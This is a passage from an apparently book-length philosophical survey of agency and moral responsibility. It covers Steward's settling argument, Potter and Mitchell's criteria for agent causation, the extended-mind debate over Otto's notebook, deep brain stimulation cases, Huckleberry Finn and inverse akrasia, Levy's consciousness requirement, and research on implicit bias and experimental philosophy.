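In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch extended this idea to cognition in general. They argued that perceiving is something an animal does by moving about, whereas many cognitive scientists thought that the mind built an inner model of a ready-made world and then worked out what to do. They cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who kept kittens in the dark except for some sessions in the light. During these sessions, some kittens walked around, pulling others in a small carriage. The riders saw much the same things, but they later bumped into objects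 as if they were blind. This is good evidence that kittens need to move to learn to see, though it doesn't show that seeing takes place outside the brain.

Varela and Humberto Maturana had earlier proposed that a living system is one that makes itself. The chemical reactions in a cell produce its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. If this process stops, the cell ceases to exist, so some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it, such as a bacterium. Thompson and others have argued that a self-maintaining system therefore has a point of view, in the minimal sense that its surroundings matter to it.

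A candle flame also keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium swims towards more sugar. That seems enough to make the swimming the bacterium's own in a way that burning isn't the candle's, though it is still far from anything we could praise or blame. *The Embodied Mind* also drew on Buddhism to argue that there is no separate self behind this activity, so its account of the living body doesn't bring back the inner owner that Parfit rejected.

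### Steward on settling

The philosopher Helen Steward makes a bolder claim in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), that if animals act at all, determinism is false. Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, sets out her argument, which in simplified form is:

1. If determinism is true, the future isn't open.
2. If some animals move themselves, it is open.
3. Some animals do move themselves.
4. So determinism is false.

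The argument rests mainly on the second premise. Steward thinks that acting means *settling* something, such as whether and when one's leg will move, and that nobody can settle a question that already has an answer. On this view, a cat would settle nothing if the state of the world before its birth fixed every movement it would ever make.

Steward (2017), in *Action as Downward Causation*, contrasts her cat with a piece of potassium. The potassium skates about and catches fire when dropped into water, and we assume that its shape, its speed and the water's temperature fix exactly where it goes. She gives the cat a bowl of wet food and a bowl of dry. A hungry cat may be bound to eat, but Steward finds it hard to believe that the laws of nature also fix which bowl it tries first and how it chews each mouthful. An agent needn't think about a question to settle it. According to a review in Philosophy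 Now, she holds that even insects and spiders can settle things.

Eagle doubts that our natural way of talking about cats tells us much about physics. Before Darwin, people correctly called animals well adapted but wrongly took this to mean that a designer had adapted them. Similarly, if physicists found that deterministic laws govern every particle in a cat, we would still say that it chose the wet food. This seems right, because we have much better grounds for believing that cats act than for believing that acting requires an open future.

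### Don't the parts do all the work?

A woman can't raise her arm unless neurons fire in her motor cortex. If she made them fire, she presumably did it by means of earlier brain activity, and we can then ask how she produced that activity. Steward thinks this regress can end only if an immaterial soul starts the process or if the woman's activity consists of neurons acting on neurons. Steward accepts the second option, but then has to explain why the neurons don't make the woman redundant.

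Steward answers that a whole can affect its own parts. She borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry: when a wheel rolls downhill, its molecules have to go round with it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that we could attribute the whole effect to the molecules in their wheel-shaped arrangement. Steward replies that molecules don't arrange themselves into wheels, and that we can't explain their arrangement without mentioning a wheelwright who wanted a wheel. But this explains how the wheel came to exist, and Kim can accept it and still insist that the molecules alone cause the motion now.

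Steward's better example is a woman swimming lengths. Habit can take care of the stroke and the breathing, but something has to slow her down behind another swimmer, stop her when she sees a friend, and get her out of the pool if the fire alarm goes off. No single muscle or reflex can do this, because it involves coordinating all of them in response to things nobody could plan for. Steward thinks animals evolved this discretionary control because instincts weren't enough, and that it belongs to the whole animal.

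Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, accepts for the sake of argument that wholes affect their parts but asks why this should require any gap in the lower-level laws. If a car demolishes a wall, the car's mass and speed may have been sufficient for the damage, but the car still demolished the wall. Steward agrees, so Beebee thinks Steward could say the same about an agent whose neurons obey deterministic laws. Steward can answer that an agent, unlike a car, settles things. But then her case against determinism rests entirely on the argument from settling, which the wheel example doesn't support. Someone who wants to show only that the swimmer herself turned round at the end of the pool doesn't need to reject determinism.

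### Eight criteria for being a cause

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, try to say what a system must be like for the whole of it to count as a cause. They give eight criteria, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. *Thermodynamic autonomy:* a boundary, such as a membrane or skin, separates the system from its surroundings, and the system uses energy to maintain the difference.
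2. *Persistence:* it lasts long enough to have effects.
3. *Endogenous activity:* it starts activity from within and doesn't merely react.
4. *Holistic integration:* its parts affect one another so much that no part determines what it does.
5. *Low-level indeterminacy:* its exact physical state and the laws of nature don't fix its next state.
6. *Multiple realisability:* different small-scale arrangements can have the same large-scale effect.
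7. *Historicity:* evolution and learning have shaped its responses, so that signals mean something to it.
8. *Agent-level normativity:* things go well or badly for the whole system, not just for its parts.

They use the fourth criterion to answer the claim that some part of the organism really does the acting. Biologists know the pathway by which a bacterium detects food and turns its flagellum, but the cell's metabolic state constantly alters how that pathway works. The pathway looks like the whole cause of the swimming only if an experimenter holds everything else steady.

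This shows that one pathway isn't enough, but not that the whole bacterium is the cause. The price of bread depends on so many interacting people and events that nobody can pick out any one that sets it, but we don't conclude from this that the economy is an agent.

The sixth criterion is a better reply to Kim. Suppose a neuron has five inputs and fires if at least three of them are active within a few milliseconds. Of the 32 combinations of active and inactive inputs, 16 make it fire. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 were active, the neuron would still have fired with 4 in place of 3. So it fired because at least three inputs were active, not because of which three. Potter and Mitchell think that causes in the brain are often patterns of this kind, which many different arrangements of neurons or molecules could have produced.

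However, a thermostat has this feature too, since countless arrangements of air molecules would switch it on, and it would work just as well in a deterministic world. So it is unclear what the fifth criterion adds. Potter and Mitchell say that randomness at the lowest level leaves some slack that organisms can exploit, but a random event in a neuron is no more the organism's doing than a determined one.

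The bacterium differs from the thermostat in its historicity and normativity. A thermostat's setting matters to the people in the room, whereas the bacterium swims towards sugar because doing so kept its ancestors alive, and it starves if it fails. Potter and Mitchell think that in animals with brains, a signal has the effects it does because of what it means for the whole animal. They say that such an animal acts for its own reasons, most of which aren't conscious.

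Potter and Mitchell also reject the standard theory of action because it seems to leave the agent no role. They argue that only an agent can have an intention, so the agent's having it causes the action. A defender of the standard theory could agree, since the agent's having an intention is the kind of event the theory cites as a cause. The disagreement about whether agents or events are causes may therefore be smaller than it looks. Potter and Mitchell's main achievement is to explain why a living thing has reasons of its own.

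### Mitchell and Sapolsky

The geneticist Kevin Mitchell developed this account in *Free Agents* (2023), which follows the evolution of choice from single cells to people. In the same year, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argued in *Determined* that nobody has any free will. He traces behaviour back through the brain activity of the second before, that morning's hormones, adolescence, the womb, the culture of the person's ancestors and the evolution of the species. He says he finds no neuron or brain whose activity is independent of this history.

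Mitchell hopes that randomness in physics and the properties of complex wholes will help his case, and Sapolsky discusses both. Sapolsky argues that randomness, even if it reached as far as behaviour, would produce random behaviour and not freedom. He accepts that complex wholes have properties their parts lack, but denies that a whole can make its parts work differently from the way such parts ordinarily work. The point about randomness seems correct. The point about wholes is less damaging to Mitchell, because the swimmer needs her neurons to be organised so that a fire alarm makes her leave the pool, and they can be organised that way without breaking the ordinary rules.

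Mitchell and Sapolsky mostly accept the same facts about an organism's history but disagree about what follows from them. Mitchell argues that an organism's past gives it reasons, and that a self with no history would have no basis for choosing. Sapolsky concludes from the past that nobody deserves anything. He describes a man collecting rubbish behind the families at a college graduation, and says that if a graduate had had that man's genes and childhood, the two would have changed places.

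This is a powerful argument against thinking that the graduate deserves a better life, but it doesn't show that somebody else wrote her essays. Sapolsky's history explains how each organism came to be the one it is, but the organism still acts. Even Potter and Mitchell say that agent causation is necessary for free will but not sufficient. If the man in the quarrel learned as a boy to leave people before they could leave him, that would help explain why he ended the friendship. It may also be a reason to go easier on him, but it isn't a reason to say that his childhood ended the friendship.

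### Organisms as processes

The philosopher of biology John Dupré argues that organisms are processes that stay stable for a time, as an eddy does in a stream. Unlike a stone, an organism has to stay active to persist, and would die within minutes if it did nothing. It also replaces much of its matter during its life. Potter and Mitchell similarly say that a pattern of activity, not the material, lasts through an organism's life. If Dupré is right, the animalists' view that a person is an organism and Parfit's view that a person is a causal series do not differ in the way a thing differs from a sequence of events.

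Anne Sophie Meincke applied this to people in *Persons as Biological Processes* (2018). She thinks both sides in the dispute about personal identity have treated change as a threat because they started from the idea of an unchanging thing. As a result, one side explains identity away and the other can't say anything informative about it. If a person is a biological process, the person lasts by changing, and biologists can investigate what keeps the process going.

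So "organism" and "causal process" can both be right. Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, goes further and suggests that there may be no smallest things, only interactions. We can accept that a cat is a process without believing this, but if it were true, we would have one less reason to think that the real causes must always be smaller than the cat.

The process view doesn't end the dispute about imaginary cases, though. When Parfit's traveller steps into the scanner, the living process on Earth stops and a psychologically continuous one begins on Mars. Someone who thinks that people are processes still has to say which process a person is. Living processes also have vague boundaries. The bacteria in a woman's gut help her digest food, and it isn't obvious whether they are part of the process that is her.

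It also doesn't follow that every part of the process is equally the person's own doing. A blush and an insult both come from the same organism, but Steward's account separates them because the man in the quarrel could have held back the insult but not the blush. On this account, he settled whether the friendship would end by speaking as he did, and he didn't have to consider the question to do so. This is an alternative to Velleman's view that the man himself played no part in that decision. But people settle many things they neither know nor care about. Someone walking across a lawn, for example, settles which ants will live. Settling the matter means that the man brought about the end of the friendship, but it doesn't establish whether he meant to, which his former friend will want to know.

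### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, think that the mind, at least, extends beyond the skin, which looks like a sensible boundary for the agent if an organism's own activity is what makes it one. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including choosing the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking if it happened in the head, it should count as thinking wherever it happens.

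Their best-known case concerns two people who want to see an exhibition in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. We say that Inga believed the museum was there even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features that make the case a clear one:

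- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- The information is easily available to him.
- He automatically accepts it when he reads it.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure about the last condition, since people might pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. The condition matters more for ownership than for belief. Suppose Otto finds "Don't trust Martin" in the notebook and snubs Martin at the exhibition. If Otto wrote it after Martin cheated him, the snub seems as much his own as if he had remembered the cheating. If Martin's rival wrote it in Otto's handwriting, the notebook would guide Otto in the same way, but we would blame the rival.

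In the quarrel, the man's resolve to end the friendship was not available to him, and he had never consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers say we might hesitate to call information someone's belief if she needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve it. Judged by these features, Otto's notebook oddly has a better claim to be part of Otto's mind than the resolve had to be part of the man's. But unlike the notebook, which has no effect until Otto opens it, a hidden resolve can guide what someone says without his consulting it.

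### Does Otto extend too?

Clark and Chalmers also say that Otto himself is partly outside his skin. They count our beliefs as part of who we are, even though we aren't conscious of most of them at any given moment. Since some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook, part of Otto must be there too. They say the only way to avoid this conclusion is to shrink the self to whatever is conscious at the moment.

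Olson, in *The Extended Self*, argues that this follows only if a thinker is literally a bundle of mental states, since a bundle is located wherever its parts are. If Otto is instead an organism that has beliefs, a belief can depend on something outside him without his being located there. A man's debts may similarly depend on records in a bank vault, though no part of him is in the vault. So Otto can keep all his unconscious beliefs without becoming smaller or larger.

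Keith Raymond Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, adds a problem about parts. If the notebook is part of Otto, and its front cover is part of the notebook, then the front cover is part of Otto. Harris thinks a more charitable reading is that Otto and the notebook together *realise* a person, so that the notebook is part of what makes up the person without being a part of the person. But he argues that no plausible theory of personal identity supports even this.

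Harris also discusses an objection from Kengo Miyazono. If a belief needs both Otto and the notebook, it may belong to the combination and not to Otto. One defence is to say that Otto *is* the combination, in which case the extended mind needs the extended self after all. But the organism existed before the notebook and seems to be thinking as it turns the pages. This defence must therefore account for two thinkers, the organism and the combination, much as Baker had to account for the person and the animal.

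In *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis* (2009), Baker prefers a more modest view, on which agents last through time and have integrated bodies, though the processes that help them think may include non-biological parts. Brie Gertler also denies that objects such as notebooks are part of the self in the sense that matters most to philosophers. This seems right about ownership too. If Otto insults somebody because of what he read in his notebook, he can't blame a part of himself in the notebook. A thief who takes it may harm Otto as badly as a blow to the head would, as Clark and Chalmers suggest, without striking Otto himself.

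Clark and Chalmers don't think consciousness extends beyond the body, because it needs faster and richer connections than a notebook can provide. Vold, in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, replies that future technology might provide them. A device with such connections would be harder to treat as just a tool, but we would still have to ask whether it had become part of the person or was only something the person used.

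### A stimulator in the brain

Deep brain stimulation already puts a device inside the skin. A surgeon passes thin electrodes into the brain and connects them to a battery-powered generator, usually in the chest, which sends electrical pulses all day. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The stimulator can change what the patient feels like doing, but unlike Otto's notebook, it holds no information about the world for the patient to consult.

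In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash some months after his brain stimulator was switched on. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old records. The man was the one who liked Cash, and it would be strange to say that the stimulator did. He liked Cash because of the stimulator's effect on his brain, just as people without stimulators like music because of what their brains are doing.

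Patients' reports vary. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 patients who were having the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt more like themselves now that the disorder had eased, while others felt they had changed. An earlier French study, by Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again 18 to 24 months after it. Their movement had improved a great deal, but 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves.

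Neither study had a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this the stimulation caused. Someone who has organised his life around an illness for ten years may feel strange when it eases, whatever the treatment. The reports are also about character, not numerical identity.

Deciding whether the stimulator is part of the patient does not settle whether he owns what he does under its influence. *Extended Selves and Beast-Machines* proposes that technology becomes part of an embodied self when it is anchored in the brain systems we use to regulate and control ourselves. A stimulator might well meet that condition. But a tumour can grow into the same systems, and few people would say that this makes its effects the patient's responsibility. It matters more whether he can still weigh reasons and act on them while the device is running.

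A Dutch patient's case shows how hard this can be. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported that stimulation had relieved the man's Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he had run up large debts. Drugs didn't control the mania. With the stimulator off, he could think clearly but was too disabled to get out of bed. The doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

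The man could think clearly only while the device was off, but he would have to live with his decision while it was on. If he were a different person in each state, one person would have sent another to a locked ward. Since there was one organism throughout, it is more natural to say that he was choosing for himself, and his doctors had good reason to ask him while the device was off, when he could best understand the question. This is a strong reason to treat the choice of hospital as his own, but a much weaker reason to blame him for the debts, which he had run up while manic and without having chosen that risk as clearly.

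## Unconscious motives and the whole self (from 1999)

A bailiff who leaves a boy's table behind out of pity he is ashamed of is a problem for Frankfurt, Watson and Velleman, who all identified the agent with motives that a person endorses or sees reason to act on. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) used such cases to argue for giving up the search for a privileged part of the person. They thought that praise and blame depend on how well an action's motives fit with the rest of the person's mind, whether or not the person approves of those motives.

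### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has run away from home and is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, like everybody he knows, that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. He meets two armed men looking for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth and can't. He says the man is white and lets them think it is his father, sick with smallpox, so they keep away. Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong.

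Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Arpaly and Schroeder call cases like Huck's *inverse akrasia*, because he does the right thing by acting against a bad judgment. Views that place Huck's real self in what he judges and endorses have the same trouble with his sympathy as with the bailiff's pity, since most readers think he deserves great credit for the lie.

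Huck's motive also matters. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly's later book on moral worth, she judges people by whether they respond to the right sorts of reasons, not by how well they govern themselves. If Huck had lied because he loved fooling adults, the lie would have been just as much his own, but he would have deserved no credit for it. He lied because he had come to know Jim as a friend who trusted him. Like the bailiff, he responded to a good reason without thinking it good enough.

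### Depth and conflict

On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the beliefs and desires behind an action are well *integrated* if they are deep and don't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. The better integrated they are, the more praise or blame the person deserves for the action, so ownership of an action comes in degrees.

Suppose a woman crossing a bridge has a sudden urge to throw her phone into the river, and does it. The act is barely hers, because the urge doesn't come from her character and conflicts with her thrift, her dislike of litter and her wish to ring her sister. When a mean man leaves a restaurant without tipping, as he has for thirty years, the act is almost completely his, even if he sincerely believes he is generous. If a daughter turns up an hour late for her father's birthday dinner, and she has both resented and loved him since she was ten, her act may be somewhere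 in between.

The account doesn't say how to weigh depth against conflict, which makes Huck a harder example than he first appears. He has heard all his life that slavery is right. If that belief is deep, his sympathy conflicts with it, and his lie is less integrated than the same lie told by a boy with abolitionist parents. It would be strange to give Huck less credit for that reason. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the belief is shallow, since it has little effect on how he treats Jim from day to day. But Huck's belief seems sincere, because later in the novel he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then tears it up and expects to go to hell for doing so.

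*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues against this whole family of views, and its title suggests the reverse of Huck's case. (*Enkrasia* is doing what one judges best.) In that reversed case, Huck would suppress his pity and hand Jim over. If sympathy is his deepest motive, the betrayal would hardly be his own, and he would deserve little blame. Yet people would blame him precisely for making himself do it. A defender of the whole self can reply that Huck's conscience is part of him too, so the betrayal also comes from who he is. That seems right, but then his conscience must also count against how well his kindness is integrated with the rest of him. It may be better to say that helping Jim and betraying him would both be fully Huck's acts, and that they deserve different responses because only the first responds to a good reason.

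### Forgetting a birthday

Huck at least meant to lie. Angela Smith (2006), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, argues that people can be responsible for things they neither chose nor controlled. In her best-known example, someone forgets a close friend's birthday and realises it a few days later. She didn't decide to forget, but what people notice and remember normally depends on what they consider important, so the friend can reasonably ask her for an explanation, and she can reasonably feel that she owes one. It would make no sense to ask her to justify a headache, because a headache doesn't depend on her judgments.

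People do treat forgetting in this way. Trakas points out in *Mnemonic agency?* that they blame someone for forgetting his mother's birthday as if he could have done otherwise, although such lapses are never intentional. Smith's account makes sense of the blame without assuming that he could have remembered. Its weakness is that forgetting is only evidence of what someone judges important, and sometimes poor evidence. A woman who has been up for three nights with a sick baby may forget the birthday of a friend she loves. Her lapse would not show how much she values the friendship, so she should apologise for missing the birthday but not for a lack of concern.

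Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, also rejects David Shoemaker's view that our practices involve three distinct kinds of responsibility, and thinks there is only one. This makes it harder to separate attributability from accountability, but the case of the envious man at the retirement party seemed to require separating them. Smith could reply that it makes sense to ask the man why he left, even if hardly anyone has the standing to do so.

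Chandra Sripada keeps the idea of a deep self but thinks it consists of what a person *cares* about, not what he judges best. A father who cares about his daughter is inclined to help her, worries when she is late and is glad when she does well, and he would not want to stop caring. On this account, an action is someone's own if it expresses one of his cares, even if he has not endorsed it or thought about it. Sripada designed the account to cover spontaneous, out-of-character and weak-willed actions. It also implies that Huck's helping Jim is his own action simply because it expresses his care for Jim.

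Sripada's account is harsher on people trying to give up drink or drugs. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, grants that Sripada may be right about Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts, but objects that the account implies real people are responsible for relapsing while they struggle to recover. For example, a man who has been sober for four months might drink at his brother's wedding because he wants to feel close to his family again. The drink then expresses his care for his family. This may be less harsh than it sounds, because the drink can be his own and still deserve little blame if it was very hard to refuse and he had done nearly everything else right.

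### Levy's consciousness requirement

The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that a person is the whole of his attitudes, not some favoured part, but draws the opposite conclusion about unconscious motives. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review of his book in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his argument. An attitude represents the whole person only once he has evaluated it against his other beliefs and desires. He can do this only with conscious information, because only conscious information is available to all those beliefs and desires. An action that comes from an unconscious attitude therefore doesn't express the person, even on Arpaly's and Smith's theories.

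The premise about consciousness comes from the global workspace model in cognitive science. On this model, many specialised processes run in the brain side by side, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Volkov (2016), in *The “Consciousness Thesis” and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy’s Research*, notes that Levy uses "consciousness" to mean information that affects behaviour and the person can report. Suppose an employer picks a man over a woman for a police post and justifies the choice with claims about qualifications, not realising that he made them up to suit a sexist preference. If he had been aware of the preference, he might have been appalled and resisted it. Levy thinks it would be unfair to treat the attitude as the employer's own when the rest of him never had a chance to reject it.

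Matt King and Peter Carruthers made a more radical objection, that people are never conscious of their attitudes, so a theory of responsibility can't require them to be. Levy, in *A role for consciousness after all*, replied that their evidence need not worry philosophers. In his book, responsibility requires a person to be conscious of the facts that give his action its moral significance, and he can be conscious of those facts without observing his own attitudes.

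So Huck is not a counterexample to Levy. Huck knew that telling the truth would send Jim back to slavery. He mistakenly thought it was wrong to prevent this, but he was conscious of what he was preventing. His case is strong evidence that people can own actions they don't endorse, but it doesn't show that they can own actions whose nature they are unaware of.

For that we need someone like the man in the quarrel, who didn't know he was ending a friendship. Levy would probably hold him responsible for speaking sharply to an old friend, since he could hear himself, but not directly responsible for the break. Smith would say that his remarks depended on how he had come to regard his friend, so the friend can demand an answer whether or not the man had noticed the change. Sripada would ask what the resolve expressed, and would count the break as the man's own if the friend had humiliated him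 and he cares about his dignity.

Arpaly and Schroeder's verdict depends on the man's history. If his resolve grew out of a resentment that had lasted for years, it was deep. His wish to make peace may have been deep as well, in which case the break was only partly his. If the resentment came from one bad week at work, the break was hardly his.

Levy's argument relies on treating an attitude that a person hasn't checked as one that doesn't fit with his other attitudes, but an unchecked attitude can still fit. The mean man's stinginess may agree with everything else about him though he has never considered it, and checking it would change nothing. Levy can answer that this agreement is luck, and that a person is more than a set of attitudes that happen to match. But it needn't be luck, since thirty years of saving money in small ways may have shaped his other attitudes without his ever thinking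 about it. Levy's argument works best for the employer, whose other attitudes would have opposed the preference, and in that case Arpaly and Schroeder would also reduce the blame.

### Implicit bias

Both sides have used implicit bias as a test case because it seems to be an attitude that people have without knowing it and that may conflict with their beliefs. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as possible. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. A person who is faster in the first round gets a score indicating a preference for White people, whatever her stated views.

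Arpaly and Schroeder would say that a sincere egalitarian's biased action is only slightly hers, since the bias conflicts with much that is deep in her. A comment on The Brains Blog's *Implicitness and the Self* draws a similar conclusion from Sripada, that people are responsible for the effects of a bias if it expresses something they care about. Levy holds that people are not directly responsible for these effects at all if they are unaware of them. These views assume that the bias is hidden and that it changes how people act, but psychologists have found reasons to doubt both assumptions.

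In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their own results before taking five IATs. The tests compared Asian, Black and Latino people with White people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. *Awareness and Calibration* reports a typical correlation of 0.65 between a person's five predictions and five scores, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications and found an average of 0.56 after correction, with 0.61 in the laboratory and 0.37 online.

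People could predict their scores fairly well just by knowing which groups others tend to favour. But in a similar study of gender stereotypes by Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, participants' scores matched their own predictions better than they matched other participants' predictions. Predicting their responses also seems to make people readier to acknowledge being biased, as Hahn and Gawronski found in six studies in *Facing one's implicit biases*. Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, concluded that strong evidence for unawareness is "surprisingly scarce".

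Newer experiments reopened the question. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, suspected that people predicted their scores from their conscious opinions. In eight experiments, they introduced 6,794 participants to unfamiliar targets and shifted their implicit and explicit evaluations in opposite directions. Participants then predicted their scores with little or no accuracy, and often predicted a change in the wrong direction. Nudler, Morris and Kurdi, in *The Explicit Anchor*, found the same with made-up words and 3,182 participants, whose predictions were worse than chance when the two evaluations diverged.

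Some recent results disagree. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, flashed an unfamiliar stimulus 30 times to some of their 204 participants, too briefly for them to see it, and never showed it to the rest. Only the participants who had received the flashes predicted their implicit evaluations accurately. In the 17 replications, people's predictions fully accounted for the link between their ordinary ratings of the groups and their scores, which is hard to explain if they had merely copied their ratings.

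People can often tell roughly how they will score on bias tests about familiar groups, but at least some of this is probably inference. Inference may be enough for responsibility. A man who learns from his bank statements how much he spends on wine can't plead ignorance just because he didn't discover it by introspection. But inferring a bias from one's opinions goes wrong when the two differ, as they do for the biased egalitarian.

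Even if Hahn is right, Levy has an answer in *Consciousness, Implicit Attitudes and Moral Responsibility*, which argues that being aware of an implicit attitude's content isn't sufficient for responsibility, because such attitudes are less connected with the rest of the mind than those people can report as beliefs. A woman who learns that a colleague she suspected of theft is innocent will drop the belief, along with her plan to lock her drawer and her doubts about recommending him. A mere association between him and theft might survive the news. This is a good reason to blame people less for associations, and Arpaly and Schroeder could fully accept it, since it concerns how well an attitude is integrated with the rest of the mind, not whether it is conscious.

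### How much difference does a bias make?

An attitude can make an action someone's own only if it helps to produce the action. In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see whether changing people's implicit scores changes what they do. Procedures that directly weakened an association lowered implicit scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations in the full set of studies, but changed behaviour by only 0.10. A change of 0.10 would put the average treated person ahead of about 54 per cent of untreated people, instead of 50. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour more, by 0.39, but barely changed implicit scores. In the 63 samples that allowed the test, Forscher and colleagues found no sign that changes in implicit scores had produced the changes in behaviour.

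Most of these studies were single sessions with students, and the measures contain a lot of error, which can hide a real effect. The results also depend on study design. In an earlier meta-analysis, Kurdi and Seitchik (2018) found a correlation of 0.37 between implicit measures and behaviour in studies with the most suitable methods, and 0.02 in those with the least suitable.

Axt, Connor and colleagues, who disagreed about implicit bias, worked together on *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026). They gave 2,114 White Americans several implicit measures, questionnaires about their racial attitudes and laboratory tasks in which they could discriminate. The questionnaires explained about 45 per cent of the differences in behaviour, and the implicit measures explained about 2.5 per cent beyond what the questionnaires explained. *Relative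 effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,108 studies, also found that implicit attitudes had a small separate effect and explicit attitudes a larger one.

Even the small effect may not come from a separate kind of attitude. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that the joint study relied mostly on two nearly identical IATs, whose scores could agree because both reflect skill at that kind of task. The correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes is 0.41 in the published model, but about 0.74 under a different assumption about the measures. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, many people with a high score have an ordinary prejudice that they know about and play down, and they can be blamed for acting on it without a theory of the unconscious. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data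 from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (June 2026) goes further and treats implicit bias as a learned pattern of responding rather than something hidden in the mind.

The IAT measures how quickly people sort words and faces. A weak link between that speed and behaviour is not evidence that unconscious motives, like the man's resolve in the quarrel, are weak or rare.

In The Brains Blog's *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy considers only actions that would have been morally different without the implicit attitude. If the effects of implicit attitudes are small, there may be few such actions. Suppose a manager scores applicants out of 100, and bias takes one point off every Black applicant's score. If the true gap between a Black and a White applicant is equally likely to be anything up to 20 points in either direction, the bias changes who gets the job only when the Black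 applicant was ahead by less than a point, which happens in one decision out of forty.

Neither the manager nor the applicant can tell which decision the bias changed, so it is hard to blame the manager for any one of them. But a company that makes 4,000 such decisions will wrongly turn away about 100 people. Those people have a complaint whether or not the bias expresses anything about the manager, and the company can answer it by changing how it scores applicants. If the manager knows about the pattern and refuses to change her method, we can hold her responsible for refusing without settling whether the bias was hers.

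## Experiments on what people count as the self (from 2007)

Philosophers writing about the self often rely on what they assume everyone would say about a case. Locke thought everyone would see that the cobbler with the prince's memories is the prince, and Arpaly and Schroeder expected readers to admire Huck's lie. In the early 2000s some philosophers began surveying people to find out what they actually say.

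In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, so if John decides to have French fries for lunch, he had to make that decision. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. More than 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

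Some of the students then had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and only 14 per cent said yes. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns his house down with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. The figure fell to 50 per cent for a shorter story in which he stabs his family.

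Nichols and Knobe suspected that horror at the murders was distorting people's judgment. In a further study, they compared a rapist with a tax cheat, both in Universe A. Cova, Strickland and colleagues report results of 64 per cent for the rapist and 23 per cent for the tax cheat in *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*. But when Feltz and Cova combined later studies, emotion explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which blunts emotion, also judged such cases much as other people do. Knobe accepts in *Free Will and the Scientific Vision* that the emotional explanation is probably wrong.

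The low figure for the abstract question also needs explaining. Most people have never studied free will, yet Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that majorities in India, Hong Kong, Colombia and the United States said nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible. In *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self* (2011), Knobe and Nichols argued that people give this answer less because of determinism than because of where they think the self begins and ends.

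### Body, mind and chooser

Knobe and Nichols distinguish three conceptions of the self. On the *bodily* conception, a person is everything from the skin inwards, as Nietzsche and the animalists hold. On the *psychological* conception, which they associate with Locke and Parfit, the self consists of memories, convictions, desires and other mental states, and a broken foot is a problem the self has to deal with.

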